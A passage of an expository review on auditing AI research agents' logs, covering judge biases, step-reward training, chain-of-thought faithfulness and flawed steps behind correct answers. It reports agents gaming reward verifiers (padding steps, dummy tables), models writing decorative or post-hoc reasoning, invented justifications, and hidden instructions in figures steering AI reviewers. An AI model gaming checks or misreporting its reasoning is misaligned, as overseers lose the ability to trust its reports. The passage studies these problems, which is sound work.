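*VeriLoop* (2026) reports similar results from a smaller test with 16 sets of code, output and reports by AI agents. Simple automatic checks caught 71.4% of the defects at no cost, and an agent that could read the files but not change them caught all of them without flagging any sound work. Sixteen cases are too few to support a claim of perfect reliability, and changing one label can affect the results a lot. The researchers had to relabel one case, originally marked as a fabricated confidence interval, because the report explained the calculation.

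These methods suit research that a computer can repeat. Most of the 936 agents' experiments involved small language models, so another agent could rerun them. But running a script can't show whether the claim about HIF-1α's phosphate group is true.

Code also can't determine what a result means. According to Maier, 552 of the agents' abstracts reported null results, and in 68% of these the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. An auditor can reproduce every number in such a paper and still approve a false conclusion.

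The study's most widely reported result deserves similar caution. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. But the rigour ratings came from two Gemini models that read only the text, and the same study tested 21 set-ups of text-only judges, all of which failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled.

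### What else the judge can see

A judge that knows how a run ended may excuse bad reasoning that led to a correct answer, or look for faults in good reasoning that led to a wrong one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) calls it "fallacy oversight" when a judge ignores broken logic and looks only at whether the result is correct. For example, a judge with this bias would accept the argument "3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits", since the conclusion is true even though the reason is wrong.

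Ling and colleagues tested whether giving judges the correct answer helps them find flawed steps in reasoning. They compared how well four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found three kinds of flaw with and without the answer. Of the 12 comparisons, 11 showed no significant difference. The exception was a tiny improvement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in finding redundant steps.

This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias. The answer could help a judge find the error in a failed solution but make it more likely to miss errors in a successful one, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The problems were also short mathematical and logical ones, which the judges could often solve themselves.

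A more direct test would use the same flawed step in three versions of an agent's log: one that ends with the correct answer, one that ends with a wrong answer, and one that stops before the answer. If the judge flagged the step less often in the version with the correct answer, the answer would be biasing the judge's verdict.

Auditors can avoid the problem by hiding everything after the step from the judge, as REFLECT does when its judges score single steps. The judge then can't see whether the agent later corrected the mistake. An auditor could therefore use two passes. In the first, one judge would decide whether the step had support when the agent wrote it. In the second, another judge would read the later steps to see whether the agent used it.

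Earlier verdicts can also bias a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that when a previous score remained in the text a judge read, it influenced the new score. The researchers tried step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning with one model on one task, and neither reduced the effect.

A false warning can sway a judge even when the judge has checked the evidence itself. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges inspected the same database after an agent had moved its contents, and both confirmed that all 200 rows were there. The judge that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert gave the work 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99. When an audit passes a log through several models, each model should therefore reach its own verdict before it sees the others'.

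People can influence an automated judge by hiding instructions in what it reads. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, cites cases collected by the website Retraction Watch in which hidden instructions in published figures could steer AI reviewers. A research agent's log contains text from many papers and web pages, so a judge that reads the tool results could encounter such instructions too.

### Training agents on step scores

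Developers can use a judge's scores to train an agent as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Rewarding steps that the judge scores highly could teach the agent to do sounder research, but it could also teach it to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Ma (2026), in *SciencePRM*, a student project at Stanford, tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model that analyses data on gene activity. The reward for each step was

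r = 0.2q,

where q is a quality score between 0 and 1, and the last step also earned a reward if the answer was correct. In one version, fixed rules calculated q. They checked, for example, whether the agent had corrected for the fact that some of a large number of statistical tests will look significant by chance. In another version, a small language model trained as a verifier supplied the score.

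With the learned verifier, the agent's success rate peaked at 53% after 20 training steps, close to the 56% it reached when Ma rewarded only correct answers. It then fell to 36% by step 60, when training ended. Ma attributes the fall to over-optimisation, in which an agent gets better at earning the reward while getting worse at the task the reward was meant to represent.

The formula may encourage this. Ma allowed up to ten turns per run. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, a ten-step run with perfect step scores and a wrong answer earns 2.0 points, while a three-step run with perfect step scores and the right answer earns 1.6. An agent could then gain more from adding steps that score well than from solving the problem.

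Ma made the fixed rules harder to exploit, so that an agent couldn't create a tiny dummy table to get credit for preparing its data properly, or write the word "adjust" somewhere in its code to get credit for correcting its statistics. Such safeguards block only the tricks a developer thinks of. A learned verifier can also fail outright. One that Ma trained without biological examples returned no readable score for 98% of steps, and the program scored those steps as zero.

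Step rewards did bring some benefits. The agent finished training with a success rate of 33% under the rules for valid science, and 21% under rules that checked only that its code ran and used real data. On a separate test that graded the analysis as well as the answer, agents trained with step rewards scored 52%, compared with 25% for those rewarded only for correct answers.

Without any training of the agent, using the learned verifier to choose the best of eight attempts at each task also raised the success rate from 18% to 46%. Perfect choices would have reached 67%. The agent cannot adapt to the verifier when its attempts are already finished, but the verifier can still choose an attempt that it mistakenly rates highly. *Time to REFLECT* found that judges were worse at picking the sound version from among four to seven flawed ones than at comparing two versions, especially when they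 had to read whole logs.

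## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Auditors read the text an agent writes, but that text may not describe the numerical computation inside the language model's network. An auditor who finds a bad step in a log can say that the step is wrong, but needs further evidence to say that the agent gave its answer because of it.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) splits this into two properties: the steps are correct, and the answer depends on them, so that changing a step changes the answer.

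Whether a step is correct and whether the answer depends on it are separate questions. In the HIF-1α run, the agent accurately reported that the protein builds up when a drug blocks the proteasome. If the model already knew the pathway's name from its training, it would have given the same answer without that step, which would make the step correct but unused. The misread drug concentration is a wrong step that every later dose depends on. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives a more extreme example of unused reasoning, in which a model says yes to any question about prime numbers, whatever reasoning it writes first. Even if an auditor confirmed every line of that reasoning, they would not learn why the model said yes.

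Researchers test whether an answer depends on a step by altering the step and letting the model continue. These experiments usually introduce a mistake into correct reasoning, whereas counterfactual replay alters steps in failed runs. If the answer changes, the model probably used the step. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

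### Errors in a supplied solution

*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to grade-school maths problems and had the models finish them. Each model saw both a correct and a damaged opening for each problem, with 100 problems per type of damage. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Damage | Average loss | Largest loss |
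|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic, such as 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 | 58 (Ministral 3B) |
| Changed units, such as minutes turned into seconds | 8.6 | 33 (Ministral 3B) |
| A false equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) |

According to the paper's abstract, wrong arithmetic lowers small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%. These figures are percentage points, and they apply only to the two smallest models. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39%, and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost none.

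Extra remarks lowered models' scores by only 0 to 6 points, but that test may have been too easy. In the paper's example, the padded text contains the whole solution, including the final answer, so a model only has to copy it.

Models handled the wrong arithmetic in different ways. GPT-4o-mini accepted that 42 + 14 = 54, halved it, and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received a solution with the line 40 − 7 = 89, called it a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also used 33. It wrote that it would review the solution but never pointed out the wrong line. All three records contain a false step, but only GPT-4o-mini's answer depends on one. Mistral Large's correction is the hardest for an auditor to spot because the only sign of it is a different number further down.

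### Errors in the model's own reasoning

A model may treat its own reasoning differently from a solution someone else supplies. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) therefore edited reasoning that the models had written themselves. They tested nine open-weight reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths, science and logic problems.

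The researchers took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at one of five points, and edited the text there. The seven kinds of edit included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. The same model then continued from the edited text eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were correct.

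The models recovered from nearly all the edits. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least often. Even after five wrong steps in one solution, the two strongest models were right more than 99% of the time.

Expressions of doubt seem to help. After an edit, models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Paraphrasing kept the content the same but removed most of these doubts, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. This is evidence that the wording affects what the model does next.

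Research agents will probably recover from errors less often, for two reasons. First, the study used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the larger models could probably have started again from the question. Second, an agent that misreads a concentration in a paper can't work out the right figure from the question and has to reopen the paper.

Some of the planted errors may also have been correct steps. In one puzzle, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N gives 12 less than nine times N. The paper's example of a wrong step is that 500 + N is 12 less than 9N, but this correctly restates the puzzle, so a model has no error to recover from.

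Agents recover from mistakes often enough that an auditor shouldn't assume a correct answer depends on a flawed earlier step. The auditor should first check which value the later steps use. If they use the right one, the agent repaired the mistake. If they use the wrong one and the answer is still correct, the mistake may not have mattered, a second mistake may have cancelled it, or the agent may have reached the answer in a way it didn't write down.

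### Recovery or pretence?

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. He contradicted the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning, reran the agent from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the two answers. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of 30 audits, which he takes as proof that the reasoning was "theater". He gives rates of 96% for science, 92% for general knowledge and 20% for maths, but 30 audits are too few to produce all three percentages.

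In one audit by Khanzadeh, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, and the agent gave almost the same answer as before. He writes that agents often notice the contradiction and return to their original answer. Von Recum and colleagues call this robustness. By Khanzadeh's measure, the agent could have counted as faithful only by accepting the false claim. But if its later text openly rejects the claim, that text does explain the answer.

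*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) reduces this ambiguity by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the written steps into the answer. For example, a model grades a chemistry student by marking checklist items true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points for the true items. If the researchers flip an item, the grade has to change.

They tested 12 models on four such tasks. On three of the tasks, models were 18 to 23 points less consistent on average when their answers had to match the steps both before and after the edit. Qwen3-235B's consistency fell from 74% to 16% when it traced the variables in a short program, probably because it could work out the result from the code without the trace. The models ran without extended reasoning, and the standard prompt didn't warn them that someone might edit their steps. Ignoring an edit that contradicts the code may be sensible,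 though explicit instructions to follow the edited steps raised consistency only a little and sometimes lowered it.

### Steps that change nothing

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measure the effect of each step separately. They slightly change the numbers in a step and record how much the model's probability of giving its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact (a change of N) and once with the earlier steps altered too (a change of S). The step's score is

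(|N| + |S|) / 2.

The second test is meant for steps such as double-checks, which may matter only when an earlier step is wrong. Suppose that altering a check lowers the probability by 0.01 when the earlier steps are sound and by 0.30 when they are not. The check's score is the average of the two, 0.155, although the first test alone would have made it look useless.

On a set of competition maths problems, more than 30% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was deleted.

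How much the text matters also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B (both from 2025) to predict each model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still reasoning. On questions that mainly tested recall, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before another model could predict it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, they improved at almost the same rate as the model reading the text, while for GPT-OSS-120B a gap remained.

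An agent's account of how it reached a textbook fact, such as the pathway that removes HIF-1α, may therefore be less informative than its account of a difficult inference. But even in longer reasoning, the last steps may not affect the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models typically settle on an answer, often in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that the later steps don't change that answer's probability.

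Some reasoning is written to fit the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could predict a model's answer before it wrote any reasoning. When they changed its internal activity to push it towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to justify that answer.

### Kambhampati's argument

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks reasoning text may only imitate thought. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, he compares this to someone talking to a fitness trainer by phone. If the trainer asks for ten crunches, the person can make straining noises and say "done" without moving, and the trainer can't tell the difference.

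Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, accept that the text a model writes before its final answer improves that answer and may sometimes make sense. They argue that nothing guarantees that it will make sense, because training typically rewards only the final answer. They suggest that the text works like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, and such an addition needn't mean anything to a person.

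The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) comes from small models trained from scratch to find a path through a maze. Some learned from paths alone, and others also saw the steps of a standard search algorithm. For a third group, the researchers swapped the steps between mazes, so each maze came with its own correct path but the search steps from a different maze. A program checked every step the trained models wrote.

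| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with valid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no steps |
| Paths with correct steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Paths with steps from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The models that learned nonsense steps did slightly better than those that learned correct ones. Another set of models was trained on correct steps from cave-like mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised their accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of solved mazes with valid steps fell from 81% to 43%.

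This shows that a model can benefit from learning to write steps that don't make sense, but sensible steps could still affect the answer when a model writes them. These models had only about 380 million parameters and were trained solely on mazes, although Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3 8B.

### Replies to Kambhampati

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). He said that the OpenAI model that settled Erdős's unit distance problem in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could read its reasoning. But OpenAI had released a summary rewritten by two experts with the help of another model. The proof shows that the model can solve very hard problems, which Kambhampati doesn't dispute, but it can't show that the text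 describes how the model found the solution.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports tests of whether models benefit from the content of their reasoning or only from its length. Across 25 models, longer versions of the same reasoning mostly did not lead to more accurate answers than shorter ones. In a related test on arithmetic, filler text of the same length brought none of the benefit of real reasoning. These models' performance therefore depended on the content of the reasoning, even if the maze models' performance did not. The results of Boppana and colleagues on hard science questions suggest the same.

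*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two. A model keeps no separate memory from one token to the next, so the text has to carry its intermediate results. The model can depend on these tokens even if their ordinary English meaning doesn't explain what it is doing, just as a person can rely on notes in a private shorthand.

The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings, especially from small models, may not apply to the newest systems. Kambhampati's warning still holds for auditors, since neither correct steps nor a correct answer guarantees the other. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the written steps have no effect, because editing them often changes what models do.

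Convincing text can also mislead the person checking it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's reasoning, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than people who saw only the answer.

### What happened, whatever the model wrote

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and their results from their argument. The tool must be able to interpret the call, and the call causes an action in the outside world, sometimes an irreversible one. The scaffold records the call and the result, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's account of them. If the agent's script used 2 mg per millilitre, the doses it printed came from that figure, even if the model described them differently.

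Somov and colleagues repeated their test with eight models, but this time had each model pass its checklist or other steps to a program that worked out the answer. The gap in consistency mostly fell below 3 points. Developers can likewise make an answer depend on a written step by having a program calculate the answer from it.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object that Ríos-García and colleagues use "reasoning traces" to mean tool calls and their results. This objection is only partly fair, because the graphs in that study also include hypotheses and interpretations from the agent's messages. But it is useful to distinguish tool results from the agent's stated reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 submitted the isopropyl ester, the recorded spectra were enough to show that its own test had contradicted that answer, even if its stated reason for submitting it was invented.

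A log can show that a database returned a paper, but not that the paper influenced the agent's answer. An auditor could test for that influence by rerunning the agent from the saved context several times with the paper and several times without it, then comparing the answers.

Auditors still need to read the reasoning text. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that an agent's written reasoning persists and guides its later decisions, so a false belief can lead to harmful actions many steps later. People may also act on the text, whether or not the written steps produced the answer. An auditor can mark the claim about the phosphate group as unsupported without knowing how the model arrived at "the ubiquitin–proteasome pathway".

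## Whether correct answers rest on flawed steps

In the HIF-1α run, the agent named the right pathway after making up part of the mechanism. Feng and colleagues write in the SCHEMA paper that models "often reach correct conclusions through structurally flawed reasoning". If they are right, a high score on a set of test questions is weak evidence of the quality of an agent's research. Testing the claim requires counting the correct answers whose reasoning contained a flaw, then checking how each flaw affected the answer, since many have no effect.

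### What becomes of a flaw

Suppose the agent planning the drug experiment correctly reports that the plate needs 48 mg. Its log could still contain any of these flaws:

- It gives the wrong year for a paper and never uses the year again.
- It reads the concentration as 2 mg per millilitre, then opens the supplier's data sheet and switches to 20.
- It writes 20 mg per millilitre from memory. It has no evidence for the figure, but the figure is right.
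- It reads the concentration as 2 mg per millilitre and later multiplies by ten for no reason, so the two mistakes cancel out.

An auditor can usually recognise the first two cases by checking which values the later steps use. In the third case, the answer depends on an unsupported but harmless step. The answer is right by luck only in the fourth case.

It is harder to tell whether a flaw was harmless or a later mistake happened to cancel it out. An auditor could restart the successful run several times from just after the flaw. If the flaw was harmless, the agent should keep reaching 48 mg. If a later mistake cancelled it out, most of the reruns should fail, because the agent is unlikely to make that mistake again. The replay experiments by Feng and colleagues, Canale and Soulis, and Liang and colleagues all started from failed runs, so they can't show how often successful agents were lucky.

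### Counts from search agents

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues measured trace-error rates, an early count of how often correct answers rest on flawed steps. The rates came from grade-school solutions only a few lines long, so they are a poor guide to agents that read dozens of web pages.

Wang and colleagues provide the largest count for research agents. They studied the 2,790 runs behind TELBench, which came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found an error in 97.3% of the failed runs and 36.9% of the successful ones. These shares imply that about 1,365 runs succeeded and that about 500 of those contained an error. The annotators didn't mark mistakes that the agent repaired or that had no effect on its path to the answer, so in all of these 500 runs the agent presumably relied on the error and still succeeded, either because the error was harmless or by luck.

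Jeon and colleagues, who developed GraphRail, checked 500 runs of the 2025 agent Search-R1 on each of three sets of multi-hop questions. They found flaws behind 19.6% of the correct answers on HotpotQA, 55.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 43.7% on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figure comes from only about 56 correct answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 57%. They require valid reasoning that is grounded in evidence and state no exception for mistakes the agent later repaired, so their figures may include all four kinds of flaw.

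These percentages depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. Let f be the share of all runs that contain a flaw, a the chance that a flawed run ends in the right answer, and b the chance that a sound run does. The share of correct answers with a flaw behind them is then

F = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b).

F can be high because flawed reasoning often leads to a correct answer (high a) or because the agent's reasoning is usually flawed (high f). The last column of the table gives a, calculated from the published shares.

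| Questions | Correct runs | Correct runs with a flaw (F) | Flawed runs that were correct (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind TELBench | about 1,365 of 2,790 | 36.9% | 27% |
| HotpotQA | 281 of 500 | 19.6% | 20% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 194 of 500 | 55.1% | 26% |
| MuSiQue | 56 of 500 | 43.7% | 5% |

On MuSiQue, Search-R1's reasoning was flawed in 94% of runs, and only one in twenty of those runs reached the right answer. Flawed runs still produced 44% of the correct answers because they far outnumbered sound ones, so the 44% is not evidence that flawed reasoning often succeeds.

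Many of the flaws were claims without evidence rather than false statements. Such claims account for 31.0 of the 43.7 percentage points on MuSiQue and 11.3 of the 19.6 on HotpotQA. They include true facts that the agent remembered from its training and never looked up. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the largest group (29.9 of 55.1 points) is runs in which the agent drew a conclusion from an irrelevant document. Some multi-hop questions also ask which of two people was born first, so a bad argument has an even chance of reaching the right answer.

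Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Gaps in evidence were the most common type of error in their collection, but runs with these gaps failed less often than runs with any of several rarer types, such as missing a check or settling too early on one candidate. Most successful runs had one error or none.

The labels may depend on whether the final answer was correct. The published figures imply that Jeon and colleagues found a flaw in every run that ended in a wrong answer, partly because one of their categories covers runs that were nearly right but failed when extracting the answer. Wang and colleagues' experts could see the correct answer as they worked, so they may have been more forgiving of a doubtful step when the agent had got the question right. If so, the 36.9% figure is too low.

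None of these counts covers the strongest models of December 2026. Newer models should make fewer mistakes on the same questions, which lowers f and therefore F. But they know more facts, so they may give more correct answers without looking for evidence. The closest results for newer models come from the study by Lee and colleagues, in which 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers failed the integrity check. That check compared each paper with the agent's own work and didn't establish whether the paper's conclusions were true, so it doesn't show how many correct answers rest on flawed steps.

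### Errors that made no difference

An experiment with medical calculations shows how common harmless errors can be. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning in a format resembling computer code. Each step has a name, inputs and outputs, so a program can check whether the model followed the required procedure. The model read a patient's notes and calculated a medical score, using either a formula or a list of rules that add points.

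The program found incorrect arithmetic in 49% of the formula calculations. Accuracy was about the same with the incorrect arithmetic (84%) as without it (83%), so about half of the correct answers followed an arithmetic error. Accuracy likely didn't drop because the test accepts any number close enough to the right one, which allows for small rounding mistakes.

Skipping a rule was more serious. The model skipped at least one rule in 14% of the rule-based calculations, and it got 21% of those right, compared with 47% of the others. A skipped rule doesn't change the score if it would have added no points for that patient, which may explain some of the 21%. The skipped rules are the errors worth fixing, but an audit that reported only the number of flawed correct answers would make the arithmetic look like the bigger problem.

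Bansal and Balaji report that models with similar success rates in OpenDiscoveryTrace made very different numbers of errors. A judge model rated 88.6% of GPT-5.4's runs as successful, 89.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 83.9% of Claude Opus 4.6's, and these differences aren't statistically significant. Yet Claude averaged 2.5 errors per run, Gemini 0.4 and GPT-5.4 0.08. They conclude that scoring outputs alone hides large differences in how the models work.

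The thirty-to-one ratio in Bansal and Balaji's comparison counts failures such as program crashes and request timeouts, which are little evidence of flawed reasoning. On their cruder count of reasoning mistakes, which relies on phrases like "let me correct", Claude had 153 and GPT-5.4 had 51, a ratio of three to one. They also don't report errors separately for successful and failed runs, so we can't tell from their data how many correct answers came from runs with errors.

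Claude made 350 tool calls and had 308 errors that Bansal and Balaji classify as tool misuse. If each error belongs to a different call, nearly nine in ten calls failed. Gemini ran slightly more Python code with far fewer errors, so some of Claude's errors may have occurred because the scaffold handled its requests badly. If so, Claude's high success rate would suggest that many of the tasks didn't require working tools.

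Success is also a weak measure here, because about 60% of the runs were on medium or hard tasks with no expected answer and counted as successful if the judge model accepted their conclusions. Bansal and Balaji tried to predict success from features such as the numbers of steps, tool calls and errors. None of their five methods did better than always guessing the more common outcome, which fits the idea that the errors were mostly harmless. But they report that always guessing that outcome was right 69.3% of the time, which doesn't match the overall success rate of 87.3%, so the test may have used different data.

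### A right result with a wrong explanation

An agent can also get a result right and then explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". He gave agents a simulator of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light at one detector could distinguish muons from electrons. Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made four each.

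Eulig already knew how to distinguish muons from electrons by the share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line, and the part of its track that sends light toward the detector produces a sharp initial burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds.

Five of Claude's attempts began with only the open question. In three of them, Claude calculated a similar-looking measure, the share of photons arriving in the first fifth or quarter of the event's own duration. With the detector 10 metres from the particle's path, this share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated them well. Claude explained that the electron's compact shower produces a sharper burst of early light.

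The same data contradict this explanation. At 10 metres, 37% of the muons' photons arrived in the first nanosecond, compared with 17% of the electrons'. Electrons scored higher on Claude's measure because they produced about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched each event so that most of its light fell in the first quarter of its duration. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons per event, the measure was 51% for each.

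Eulig counts a case as a correct result with a flawed explanation only if the result holds up when he recalculates it from the agent's data and the explanation either contradicts those data or claims more than they support. He found 4 such cases in Claude's 20 attempts and 3 in the Gemini models' 8. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, but the full paper classes one Gemini attempt as an ordinary failure. In that attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, but the actual separation was barely better than chance.

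The rate is higher among attempts in which the agent could have made this mistake. In seven of the 28 attempts, the agent did not explain its final measure. In another seven, the prompt gave the agent the right measure and the physics behind it, and none of its explanations were wrong. In half of the remaining 14 attempts, the agent reached a correct result but gave a wrong explanation.

In a separate test, Eulig planted a false statement in the prompt, that electrons should produce more early light. Claude rejected it in all five attempts because the data showed the opposite. In one attempt, Claude then defended its preferred measure by claiming that a muon's track geometry spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. It didn't check this claim against its own table, which gave a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, almost the same as the 6.5 for electrons.

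When Claude followed a five-step procedure that required agents to list what could be wrong with their conclusions, none of its five attempts reached a correct answer through flawed steps. This may not mean that Claude reasoned better, because in four attempts it chose a measure such as the number of photons and gave no explanation that could be wrong. Both Gemini models gave wrong explanations under the same procedure.

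These results show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Eulig studied one simulated task, labelled all the attempts himself after they had finished, and used models that are now old. He also writes that the agents' explanations faithfully reflect how they reached their conclusions, but acknowledges elsewhere that he didn't test this.

### Testing SCHEMA's claim

Feng and colleagues infer from a comparison of ten models that correct answers often come from "shortcut reasoning". They plot each model's accuracy against its weighted severity score and find only a weak relationship. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini both answered 59% of the protein questions correctly, but their severity scores were 0.362 and 0.268.

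In their published table, accuracy and severity scores have a correlation of 0.24 for the protein questions and 0.47 for the pathology questions, so the more accurate models tended to have slightly worse severity scores. With only ten models, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.46 to 0.75 and from −0.23 to 0.85, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

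A precise correlation wouldn't settle the question either, because averages for whole models don't show whether the flaws and the correct answers occurred in the same runs. Suppose two agents each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly:

- The first reasons perfectly in its 60 correct runs and has a severity of 0.5 in each of its 40 failures.
- The second has a severity of 0.2 in every run.

Both agents have an accuracy of 60% and an average severity of 0.2, so a chart of accuracy against severity would show them as the same point. However, none of the first agent's correct answers rests on a flawed step, while all of the second's do.

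A more basic problem is that SCHEMA by default scores only runs that ended in a wrong answer. If Feng and colleagues kept that setting for their main results, the scores contain no information about correct answers. The first agent in the example would then score 0.5 and the second 0.2, so the agent whose correct answers were all sound would look less honest.

The default could also produce the positive correlation without any shortcut reasoning. A more accurate model fails mainly on the hardest questions, and it may make more unsupported claims on those than a weaker model makes on the easier questions it gets wrong.

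SCHEMA's replay experiment covered only failed runs too, so neither part of SCHEMA, at least with its default settings, examines a correct answer.

The claim could still be true. In 382 of the 800 protein questions, the agent must choose among four statements, and random guessing would get about a quarter of those right. Wang and colleagues and Jeon and colleagues also found flaws behind some correct answers. The evidence for the claim comes from their counts, not from the SCHEMA results.

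Feng and colleagues could test the claim with the runs they have already saved. They would run the claim check on both correct and incorrect runs, then report how many of each model's correct answers followed at least one refuted claim. They would count unverifiable claims separately. People would then have to read a sample of the correct runs that contain refuted claims to see whether the agent used those claims. The automatic part should be affordable, since the whole evaluation of ten models cost about $350.

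### When a flaw behind a right answer matters

Sometimes it doesn't matter how an agent found its answer. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. Such a function's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the first.

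A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the Jacobian determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means no function can recover the input from the output. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. The conjecture would still be false even if Fable's log contained false claims, wrong turns and invented references.

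Eulig accepts that checking outcomes is enough in some less clear-cut cases too. If a laboratory tests a program that sorts images and then uses it on the same kind of images, the test results are a fair guide to how it will perform, so the laboratory doesn't need to know why the program works.

A mechanism is different because people use it to predict what will happen in untested cases. The biologist with the correct answer about HIF-1α could still plan her next experiment around the invented phosphate group. Similarly, a physicist who believed that electrons produce the sharper burst of light, when muons actually do, might design a detector around that mistake.

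In both examples, the agent's answer doesn't depend on the flaw, but the flaw causes harm when a person later relies on it. An auditor who discards every flaw the agent didn't use would therefore miss some of the most damaging ones. The wrong publication year can stay on the list of minor errors, but an explanation in the final report needs checking even if the result didn't depend on it.

Flaws behind correct answers also matter in training. Leng and colleagues point out that if a developer rewards only correct answers, training reinforces everything the model did in a successful run. A model that skips a rule and still answers correctly becomes more likely to skip rules in future, even when a patient's score depends on them.

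When a question has no answer key, a flaw in the log is a warning that the answer may be wrong. In the collection by Wang and colleagues, about 96% of the runs without an error ended in the right answer, compared with 27% of the runs with one. The difference is likely to be smaller in practice, because the experts who labeled these errors knew the correct answers, and automatic auditors still miss many errors.

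Eulig proposes a low-effort way to check an explanation. An auditor works out what the agent's explanation predicts under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, then compares the prediction with data. For example, if an agent says that light from muons is always more spread out because of the shape of their track, the auditor checks whether this holds at another distance. If it doesn't, a person reviews the explanation before anyone relies on it.

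This check caught four of Eulig's seven cases. Catching the other three took a second check, which recalculated the results with the measure he already knew to be correct. That wouldn't be possible for a new discovery. He also designed both checks after labelling the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how well the checks would work on new ones. An explanation that passes may still be wrong, because it could fail under conditions nobody has tried.

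In a simulator, the check requires at most one more run. Checking the claim about the phosphate group would require a laboratory experiment, so the biologist should first look in the paper that the agent cited.
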